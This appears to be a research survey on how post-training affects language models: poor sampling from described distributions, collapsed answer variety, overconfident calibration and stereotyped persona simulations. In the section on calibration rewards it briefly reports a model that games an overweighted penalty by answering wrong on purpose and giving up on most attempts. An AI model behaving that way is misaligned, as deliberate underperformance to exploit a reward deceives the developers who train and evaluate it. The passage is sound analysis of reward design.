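In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose among three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same shares as for the 100 people in the earlier example. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, the model picked the first option 98% of the time.

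The model cannot see its earlier answers, but it only has to give the three options the right probabilities, because each answer is then drawn at random using those probabilities. The instruction clearly affected GPT-4o's choice. When told to choose A with probability 70% and B with 30%, it always chose A, and when the numbers were swapped, it switched to B. When the researchers asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, the model stated it correctly. Over five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when the model sampled and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

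Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some targets, the log-probability of the top option was more than 14 above that of the runner-up, or odds of over a million to one. A temperature of T divides that gap by T. A 70/30 split has a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so producing one would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The model did no better without a target to follow. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When 42 was forbidden, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. Five other model families each had their own most frequent answer. People have favourite numbers too, so a faithful copy of people would not choose evenly either, but it would be strange for 97% of a crowd to pick the same number.

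Jang and colleagues then looked for the stage responsible, using OLMo-2, the generation before Olmo 3. The average distance from the target rose at every step:

| OLMo-2 after | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| RLVR | 0.442 |

Three other base models changed in the same direction after post-training, with averages rising from about 0.20 to between 0.34 and 0.54. One of the three, Mistral, has no RLHF stage according to its public description, so preference tuning can't be the only cause. Base models are not good samplers either, since all three missed badly on both five-option tasks.

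More training does not in itself make a model sample worse. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, much of it code, sampled slightly better than the base model (0.17 against 0.20, where lower is better), while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. The researchers could also increase or reduce the damage. They took the difference in weights between OLMo-2's base model and its SFT version and added a multiple of it to the base model. Adding all of it gave a distance of 0.317, and adding 125% gave 0.410.

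The same failure distorts simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues took 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, each with five ordered answers, and had GPT-4o answer as 100 personas described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers differed from the real ones by 0.46 on average. When they instead asked GPT-4o once for the percentages, without personas, the difference was 0.22. Grief-Albert and colleagues found nearly the same gap with a different model and different questions, so it is unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o.

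When the team repeated each pairing of persona and question 50 times, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. One real person might well be that consistent, but a persona with six traits stands for thousands of people who disagree, and a faithful copy would show their disagreement. Using descriptions of actual respondents as personas did not help, as the distance was 0.48. Describing also gave a smaller distance than sampling on the 25 questions that the model described worst, at 0.34 against 0.49.

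A single description of the distribution doesn't help when each simulated person must give a separate answer, for instance so that they can talk to one another. Jang and colleagues instead shuffled the order of the options and varied the wording from call to call, which cut the distance from people's answers from 0.46 to 0.36 without any extra calls. Almost any added randomness would bring answers this uniform closer to people's, so the team compared the new spread with an even split and with the distribution that the same model gave when asked to describe it. On two open models, the pooled answers moved towards the described distribution and ended up closer to it than to an even split.

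### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user can get fresh ideas from another company's model when one model keeps repeating itself. They used 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and reported on 25 models in detail.

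Each model's answers to the same request were very alike. In 79% of model-request pairs, the answers' embeddings had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may have shared data or been trained on one another's output, but did not test either explanation.

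The similarity of 0.8 was originally compared with that of answers to *different* requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but almost any two texts on the same subject would score higher than that. For a stricter baseline, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range between companies is therefore about what two quite different ideas would score.

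Even in the harder comparison, the models' answers resembled one another more than different ideas do. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in the original study. In the metaphor task, the concentration is clear without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, and 90% compared time to a river.

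But people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so a faithful copy of people might also use that metaphor very often. Neither team has a human sample to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) is an earlier study of older models, but it compares them with people, which the larger study does not. It used the models to simulate populations of individuals in two areas where psychologists had already recorded how people's concepts differ. It then compared the variation within each simulated individual with the variation across the whole population, to check whether the individuals had somewhat different concepts, as real people do, or whether the answers varied only as one inconsistent person's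 would. No model reached human diversity, and models with preference tuning were generally less diverse than versions with instruction fine-tuning alone.

### Asking for several answers at once

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no fix at the time of use can address the collapse in variety on its own. But their evidence rules out only one such fix, switching off the model's reasoning, which didn't help. Changing the request does more to recover variety.

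Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. The idea is that a post-trained model still returns its most probable reply, but when the request is for a distribution, that reply contains several different jokes. Asking for survey percentages uses the same approach, and Jang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods on their survey questions.

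For the Tulu 3 model after DPO, verbalized sampling kept 67% of the base model's variety on poems, while the ordinary request kept 24%. Averaged over a range of commercial and open models, the variety scores were:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

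Asking for a list without probabilities produces most of the gain in variety, about 60% of it for poems and stories and nearly 90% for jokes. The probabilities mattered more in human ratings of stories. On a four-point scale of how different two texts were, stories scored 2.74 when requested one at a time, 2.76 when requested as a list and 3.06 when the list included probabilities. For jokes, raters saw hardly any difference in variety between lists with probabilities and lists without them.

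*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers at once, or worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possibilities and the verbalized version 87%. For variety, it is probably better to start by asking for a list, and to add the probabilities if the answers still look alike.

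Verbalized sampling takes extra computation, because the model has to write five answers for the user to get one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the basic version also lowered the quality of poems, more so in smaller models. It is also unclear whether the recovered variety matches the variety among people. For questions such as "Name a US state", the researchers compared the answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, which isn't the same as how often people would name it. Another of their tests did use human behaviour, from conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 simulated the donations about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the real conversations.

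When a prompt asks for a single answer, rewording it helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to think of the metaphor most language models would choose and then pick another. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

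### Changing the training

Springer and colleagues also tried asking for several answers, which raised variety but did not restore it to the base model's level. Their own remedy starts in pretraining, where another language model adds short tags to each passage of the training text, such as its topic, its setting and the people in it. The new model learns to write these tags before the passage. The SFT examples also carry tags, but the training loss excludes them, so the model learns how a helpful answer reads without learning which subjects happened to be common in the fine-tuning examples. When someone later asks for a story, the model first samples tags from what it learned in pretraining, such as a Baghdad setting, and then writes a story to fit them.

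In the largest model they trained, with 2.5 billion parameters, story variety was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags, which recovered about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 62.3% with the tags and 62.4% with ordinary SFT. The tags have to be present from the beginning of training. Adding them only at the SFT stage recovered little, so the method is of little use for existing models trained without them. Springer and colleagues also stopped after SFT, so whether the variety would survive preference tuning is untested. The method preserves the mix of subjects in the pretraining text, which may be a poor match for what people would say if asked.

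Other researchers change the objective in later stages. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) trains agents to prefer a wider range of successful strategies. This raised the success rate by 10 percentage points and coverage of different strategies by 0.04. Ordinary DPO, from the same starting point, raised success by 2 points and lowered coverage by 0.05. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists several versions of RLVR that add a reward for variety. Some of them measure variety by how few words two answers share. The Olmo 3 stories show the risk in that measure, since a model can satisfy it by telling the same story in different words.

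The most direct way to recover the variety of a particular population is to fine-tune a model on that population's answers. Skobelev and colleagues did this with four chat models, which approached the human level of variety on three large surveys, the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, the rate at which two answers matched was typically within 10% of the human rate for every model on every survey. The improvement also held when the models were compared with respondents whose answers they had not seen in training.

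Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model's answers less varied. Qwen3.5-2B, the model that began closest to human variety, became much more repetitive after a little fine-tuning. On the General Social Survey, its answers matched one another 2.2 times as often as people's did. Its variety recovered with more data.

Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more examples from a general collection of instructions and responses made models less varied. Skobelev and colleagues used answers from thousands of people and found that more examples brought variety to the human level. These results are consistent, because in both cases the model's variety moved towards that of its examples.

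Matching human variety sometimes means reducing a model's variety. On programming problems, the similarity between a model's solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on human solutions made two of the four chat models less varied. Loss of variety is therefore common but not inevitable, and a method that always adds variety would have made those two models worse at imitating people.

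A model's answers can vary exactly as much as people's do and still not copy them faithfully. If people answer A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two people picked at random give the same answer 38% of the time. If a model answers A, B and C 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, two of its answers also match 38% of the time, but 30 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the human percentages.

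## What happens to a model's confidence after post-training?

When post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives, it also raises the probability of the answers that remain. People and programs often read that probability as a sign of how likely an answer is to be right, so the narrowing can mislead them even when the answer hasn't changed.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

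The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ_b (answers in bin b / all answers) × | share right in b − average confidence in b |

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (points) |
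|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 percentage points, and the model is overconfident. It could reach an ECE of 0 without learning anything by giving every answer a confidence of 65%, its overall accuracy. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 if confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

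"Confidence" can mean several things. On a multiple-choice question, it can be the probability the model gives to the letter of its answer. For free-text answers, researchers can ask the same question many times and take the share of replies that give the same answer, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same. Or they can ask the model to state a number, such as "90% sure". Of these measures, most chatbot users see only the stated number. The model generates that number as text, so it may not match the probabilities that produced the answer.

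### Why prediction leads to calibration

In the middle row of the table, the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss on those 50 questions is −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3), or 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. A model trained to minimise this loss should therefore lose its overconfidence, provided it can learn to recognise when it is overconfident.

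Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from the calibration of single tokens to calibration on the meaning of whole answers, which they call semantic calibration. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no rule such as "where confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%" would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved.

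A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer in any phrasing, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. It can do that only if it can predict from the question how often it would end up answering "Paris". It doesn't have to predict whether "Paris" is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Training with preferences or rewards can break calibration, because those objectives don't penalise mismatches between confidence and accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its final answer before working through the steps.

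More than 650 experiments tested the predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, because a model that knows little can still have suitably low confidence.

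Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than a version with both SFT and DPO.

Reasoning step by step made base models underconfident on mathematics. Their most common final answer was nearly always right, but only a weak plurality of attempts reached it. If a model answers each problem correctly in 60% of attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, its confidence is 60% even though its most common answer is always right. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on harder problems, so post-training does not always lead to overconfidence.

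The team also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They trained a small add-on to predict a base model's answers from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three answer styles, the models whose answers were easy to predict this way were also the well-calibrated ones.

### Six models before and after

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence using the probabilities of the four option letters. With the same prompt, the post-trained models were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.1 points higher. The increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 32 points for the 4-billion-parameter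 Gemma 3. In all three model families, ECE rose less for the larger model.

Putting the question in the chat format, which separates the user's messages from the assistant's, raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and expected calibration error by another 2.7.

The researchers suspected that models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. They placed each of the four answer options in either the assistant's earlier reply or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the option was in the assistant's reply, depending on how they asked. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% when the options came from the assistant and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

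The models had not chosen most of these answers, so an answer's place in the conversation is enough to raise their confidence in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple fix. It lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average in the six open models and requires no access to a model's weights.

### How much of the shift is sharpening?

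Take the 100 yes-or-no questions again, but with a calibrated model, whose confidence is 55%, 60% and 80% in the three groups. Sharpening its probabilities, as a lower temperature does, changes the confidence but not the answers:

| Temperature | Confidence in the three groups | Right answers | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55%, 60%, 80% | 65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60%, 69%, 94% | 65 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 69%, 84%, over 99% | 65 | 20 |
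| near 0 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 65 | 35 |

Rewards can push a model's confidence toward zero or one. Suppose a model has to judge whether an answer is right, and 60% of similar answers are. Prediction training favours saying "yes" 60% of the time. But if each correct judgement earns 1 point, doing so earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always saying "yes" earns 0.6. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, describe this pattern in several released models, whose confidence stayed near zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one above some threshold.

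In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked how overconfidence grew during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 88% to over 98%. The part of its expected calibration error that comes from overconfident bins rose from 31 to 36 points, even though the model became more accurate. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) attributes part of this effect to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, giving every token of an answer the same credit. In its experiments, probabilities rose towards certainty even along lines of reasoning that stayed wrong.

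If sharpening were the whole explanation, a single temperature above 1 would restore the lost calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called DACA, which comes close to checking this. DACA takes the questions on which a base model and its post-trained version choose the same option, and finds the temperature that best matches the post-trained model's probabilities to the base model's. In three models, applying this temperature removed between 56% and 77% of the ECE on MMLU. Sharpening therefore seems to account for most of the shift on multiple-choice questions.

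Sharpening explains less in other results. Tan and colleagues also fitted temperatures using labels of which answers were right, and for Llama 3.1 the ECE averaged 9 points higher when they applied a temperature to a different set of factual questions. The correction needed apparently varies with the questions. Post-training can also change which of two yes-or-no judgements has the higher confidence, which sharpening can't do. When Xie and colleagues applied DPO to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its AUROC on school mathematics fell from 0.77 to 0.63.

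The same experiment is weaker evidence about what causes overconfidence. Xie and colleagues trained the model with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same questions, including ones about whether its own answers were right. SFT cut average ECE from 16.3 to 3.4 points. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE, to 13.5 and 11.7, mainly because accuracy improved, although the paper's abstract says they "degraded confidence reliability". The model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the result shows that SFT can repair calibration but not that rewards had damaged it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast. GRPO made models about 3% more accurate than SFT did but left most of their confidence near 100%, while SFT brought confidence closer to accuracy.

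But SFT doesn't always keep a model calibrated. On trivia questions, Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 16 points for OLMo 2 after SFT alone, 20 after DPO and 21 after RLVR. The theory guarantees calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the same benchmarks they tested, whereas an assistant's SFT examples cover all kinds of requests and may do little to calibrate its confidence about trivia.

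### Rewards for sounding sure

Sharpening alone would make a model repeat whichever confidence it already stated most often, which could be a modest 70%. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models, which stand in for human judges in RLHF, push that number upwards. They took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently rated the confident version higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

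As expected, two assistants stated a wide range of confidence scores on common-sense questions after SFT alone, but mostly high ones after preference tuning. Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on school mathematics by 6.4 points, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Some of the training prompts also included a request for a confidence score, which might have helped by itself. But calibration was also better than in a run that used the same prompts with the original reward model. That result is stronger evidence that the reward model's bias toward high confidence matters than the comparison before and after preference tuning.

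Stated confidence is still a poor guide to correctness in some recent models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed so reliably between models that a confidence score mainly indicated which model had produced it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4.

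Post-training isn't the only reason a model's stated confidence can be unreliable. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a linear probe on the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter base model to predict how often it would get each question right. The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's real accuracy over 50 attempts, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. But the direction in the activations that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that tracked stated confidence (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). So even before post-training, the network contained good information about its own accuracy that hardly affected the confidence it stated.

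Miao and Ungar also added the base models' stated-confidence direction to the activations of the post-trained versions. This could move Llama 3.1's average stated confidence from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%. The direction therefore still affects stated confidence after post-training, but this test doesn't show whether the information about accuracy also remains.

### Repairs that draw on the base model

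Tan and colleagues offer better evidence on that point. In the simpler of their two methods, the base model reads the post-trained model's answer, and the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens serves as the confidence. The other method avoids running a second model. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's final activations to those of the base model on the same text, and then applies only the base model's last layer. Neither method needs to know which answers are right. On MMLU, the ECE in percentage points was:

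| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model's own probabilities | 10.7 | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| Temperature matched to the base model (DACA) | 4.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Linear map to the base model's activations | 3.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Base model reads the answer | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

Post-training can't have erased the information, because a linear map can recover this much of it. The map also worked about as well on question sets it had not been trained on, while a fitted temperature did not. DACA is the simplest fix, but it works only on multiple-choice questions.

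The repairs are less complete on free-text answers. Having the base model read the answer cut ECE by 56% on average across five datasets, but still left an ECE of 23 to 32 points on one of them, Natural Questions. Averaging token probabilities may cause part of the remaining error, because the average depends on how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be right. Sampling the post-trained model repeatedly and measuring how much its answers varied was also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 19 to 36 points on trivia, perhaps because these models repeat the same answer even when it is wrong. All the methods in the table require the base model's weights or probabilities, which companies seldom release for their best models.

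A developer can instead reward calibration during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives one such reward as

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is smallest at c = 0.6. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of reward improves calibration at some cost in accuracy. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. It matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, and its ECE was 12.8 points, compared with 43.5 for the starting model.

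If the penalty is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more by answering wrong on purpose. With the penalty doubled, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a model that learned this kind of trick and gave up in six of its eight attempts at one question.

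### Calibrated to the truth or faithful to people

All of these repairs aim to match a model's confidence to how often it is right, not to the spread of human answers. Suppose that on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, 90% of people answer correctly, and on the other 20, 70% of people answer incorrectly. A model that copies these people exactly is 90% confident on the first group, where its most common answer is always right, and 70% confident on the second, where that answer is always wrong. Its distance from the human answers is zero, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22 points.

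Another model might give one answer to each question a probability of 95% and be right 95% of the time. Its ECE would be zero, but its total variation distance from the people would be 0.65 on each question where it avoids their misconception.

Base models can be well calibrated on trivia because most text gives the same, correct answer to a trivia question. When a model spreads its probability over several answers to such a question, the spread reflects uncertainty about the correct answer, whereas on a survey question it should reflect real disagreement among people. In both cases, prediction training rewards the model for matching what people wrote. Where people often write something false, matching what they wrote conflicts with being calibrated to the truth, so Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect base models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.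 Questions of taste or politics may have no correct answer to be calibrated to, though it is still possible to check how well a model predicts a given respondent's answer.

Sharpening can damage both how well a model's confidence tracks the truth and how well it matches the spread of human answers, but a repair may restore only one. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers, which brings confidence closer to the truth but doesn't teach the model how people's answers vary. Fine-tuning on survey responses, as Skobelev and colleagues did, restores that variation, including any errors that people share. A model could assign a 95% probability to B being correct and also predict that only 30% of people would choose it, but a single set of probabilities over the answers can't express both.

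## When do simulated people turn into stereotypes?

Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer a question about taxes many times as a 70-year-old and treats the replies as a survey. The results may exaggerate the importance of age in two ways. The simulated 70-year-olds may resemble one another more than real ones do, and they may differ from simulated 30-year-olds more than the real age groups differ.

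Critics often say that models "flatten" groups, which can mean either that people within a group vary too little or that the groups differ too little from each other. The first error makes the group label look more important than it is, and the second makes it look less important.

### How much a group label explains

Both kinds of error change the share of variance explained by group membership, which statisticians call η² (eta squared):

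η² = variance between the groups' averages / total variance of the answers

It is 0 when all groups have the same average. It is 1 when the groups differ and everyone within a group gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, in which shares p and q say yes and m is the average of p and q,

η² = (p − q)² / (4 × m × (1 − m))

Suppose 55% of group X and 45% of group Y agree with a statement. Group membership explains 0.1² / (4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1%, of the variance in answers. A model that has learned these percentages exactly will still distort them if something makes its likely answers even more likely. For example, sampling at a temperature of 1/3, which cubes the probabilities and rescales them, gives about 65% and 35%, and membership explains 8.5% of the variance. If the model always gives each group's most common answer, every simulated member of X agrees,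 no simulated member of Y does, and membership explains all of the variance.

The result is different if the groups start at 70% and 60%:

| Sharpening | X and Y, starting at 55% and 45% | Variance explained | X and Y, starting at 70% and 60% | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55%, 45% | 1% | 70%, 60% | 1.1% |
| Third power | 65%, 35% | 8.5% | 93%, 77% | 4.7% |
| Tenth power | 88%, 12% | 58% | over 99%, 98% | 0.8% |
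| Most common answer only | 100%, 0% | 100% | 100%, 100% | no variance left |

A little sharpening widens the gap here too, from 10 points to 16. But most people in both groups agree with the statement, so further sharpening pushes agreement in both towards 100% and the difference disappears. Sharpening can therefore exaggerate a difference on one question and erase it on another, depending on whether the groups' most common answers differ.

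When the groups start at 55% and 45%, the overall average stays at 50% in every row. When they start at 70% and 60%, the average climbs from 65% to 100%, and anyone who compared it with a real poll would notice.

A model's η² can be too high because the model exaggerates the gap between groups or because it understates the variation within them. Suppose two groups' average ratings are 0.2 points apart, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains 1% of the variance. If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, membership explains 50%, although the groups are no further apart. Reporting the gap alongside η² helps distinguish the two errors.

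### Four models and two surveys

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) applied both measures to ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model received a real respondent's profile, with details such as age, sex, education and political views. It either predicted that person's answer or gave a probability for every option. They used about 100 respondents per question and ran each prompt twice.

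Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explain about 10% of the real variation and 60% to 69% of the simulated variation.

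Chen and colleagues also worked out how relying on the simulation would affect a marketing or policy team. With Sonnet's single answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. A team looking for the highest-scoring group would have picked the wrong one in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international cases, it would have found a gap of at least 25 points where real groups differ by 10 or less. On the question of whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differ by less than 5 points across education levels, but Sonnet's differed by 74.

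Some of these gaps may come from small samples. The human figures use the full surveys, while the model's use about 100 simulated people per question. If 100 real people were split evenly into seven groups, each drawn from a population in which 20% agree, the highest and lowest groups would still differ by nearly 30 points on average. Simulated answers vary less between draws, but a comparison with equally small samples of real people would have been safer. The largest results are well beyond this kind of noise, since seven groups would explain about 6% of the variance among 100 people by chance, and they explained 67% among the simulated people.

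The study also compared the models with simple predictors that use no language model, including a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. On the American survey, the table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly, the language models at best equalled it, and a logistic regression reached 62%. On the international survey, the table scored 39% and the models' single answers scored 17% to 25%.

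These scores also show a problem with using single answers to detect stereotyping. The prompt asked the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer, and the best prediction is the most common answer for that profile. A perfect predictor, like the lookup table, would therefore answer "yes" for everyone in the 55% group and "no" for everyone in the 45% group. When the model may give only one answer, predicting individuals accurately conflicts with producing a realistic spread of answers. But the models also overstated the importance of demographics when they gave probabilities, which don't require a single best guess.

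Larger models did no better than smaller ones. When the models gave probabilities, Sonnet's typical excess in η² was about 0.10 on both surveys, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Haiku. When they gave single answers on the international survey, the excess was 0.14 for the large Llama and 0.03 for the small one. The smaller models' lower excess may not reflect better knowledge of the groups, since erratic answers also reduce the share of variance that group membership explains.

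### How far sharpening explains the exaggeration

Some models do come close to giving only the most common answer. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models answer opinion questions as members of eight demographic groups. In 88% of cases, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option. It was good at identifying the overall majority opinion, but its answers were further from the real distributions of people's answers than random answers would have been.

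The earlier comparison on Pew questions also fits this explanation. Post-trained models, which are usually sharper, exaggerated the differences between groups, while base models shrank them.

But the errors can't all come from models overstating how many people in a group give its most common answer. A model that returned the true most common answer for each profile would do about as well as the lookup table. On the American survey, three of the four models did nearly as well as the table. On the international survey, their single answers scored 14 to 22 points below it, so the models were often wrong about which answer was most common.

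On a yes-or-no question, sharpening also can't reverse which group agrees more. But *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, a 2026 study of survey simulation, cites earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues in which the associations between simulated people's characteristics and their answers often differed from the real ones and sometimes had the opposite sign. Some of the models' estimates of how groups answer must therefore be wrong before any sharpening.

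### When the persona crowds out the topic

Stereotypes are easier to see in free text than in survey answers. In *CoMPosT*, a 2023 study of caricature, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write online comments and interview answers as 15 personas, with 100 replies for each combination of persona and topic. They scored the replies in two steps.

The individuation score is the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell the persona's replies from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. A score of 0.5 means that it can't tell them apart. The exaggeration score then shows whether a reply is more about the topic or the persona. The researchers found the words that distinguish replies about the topic from replies by the persona when the prompt names no topic, and used their embeddings to define an axis from one to the other. If s is the average similarity of a set of replies to this axis,

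exaggeration = [ s(persona on topic) − s(person on topic) ] / [ s(persona, no topic) − s(person on topic) ]

A score of 0 means the replies read like anyone's comments on the topic, and a score of 1 means they read as if the model had been given only the persona.

In the interview format, the classifier was over 95% accurate for every persona, so individuation scores couldn't be used to identify the worst caricatures. Exaggeration scores varied more. In the online forum format, they were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones. When the topic was computers and electronics, the simulated person with no specified identity wrote about computers, but the nonbinary persona wrote about identity.

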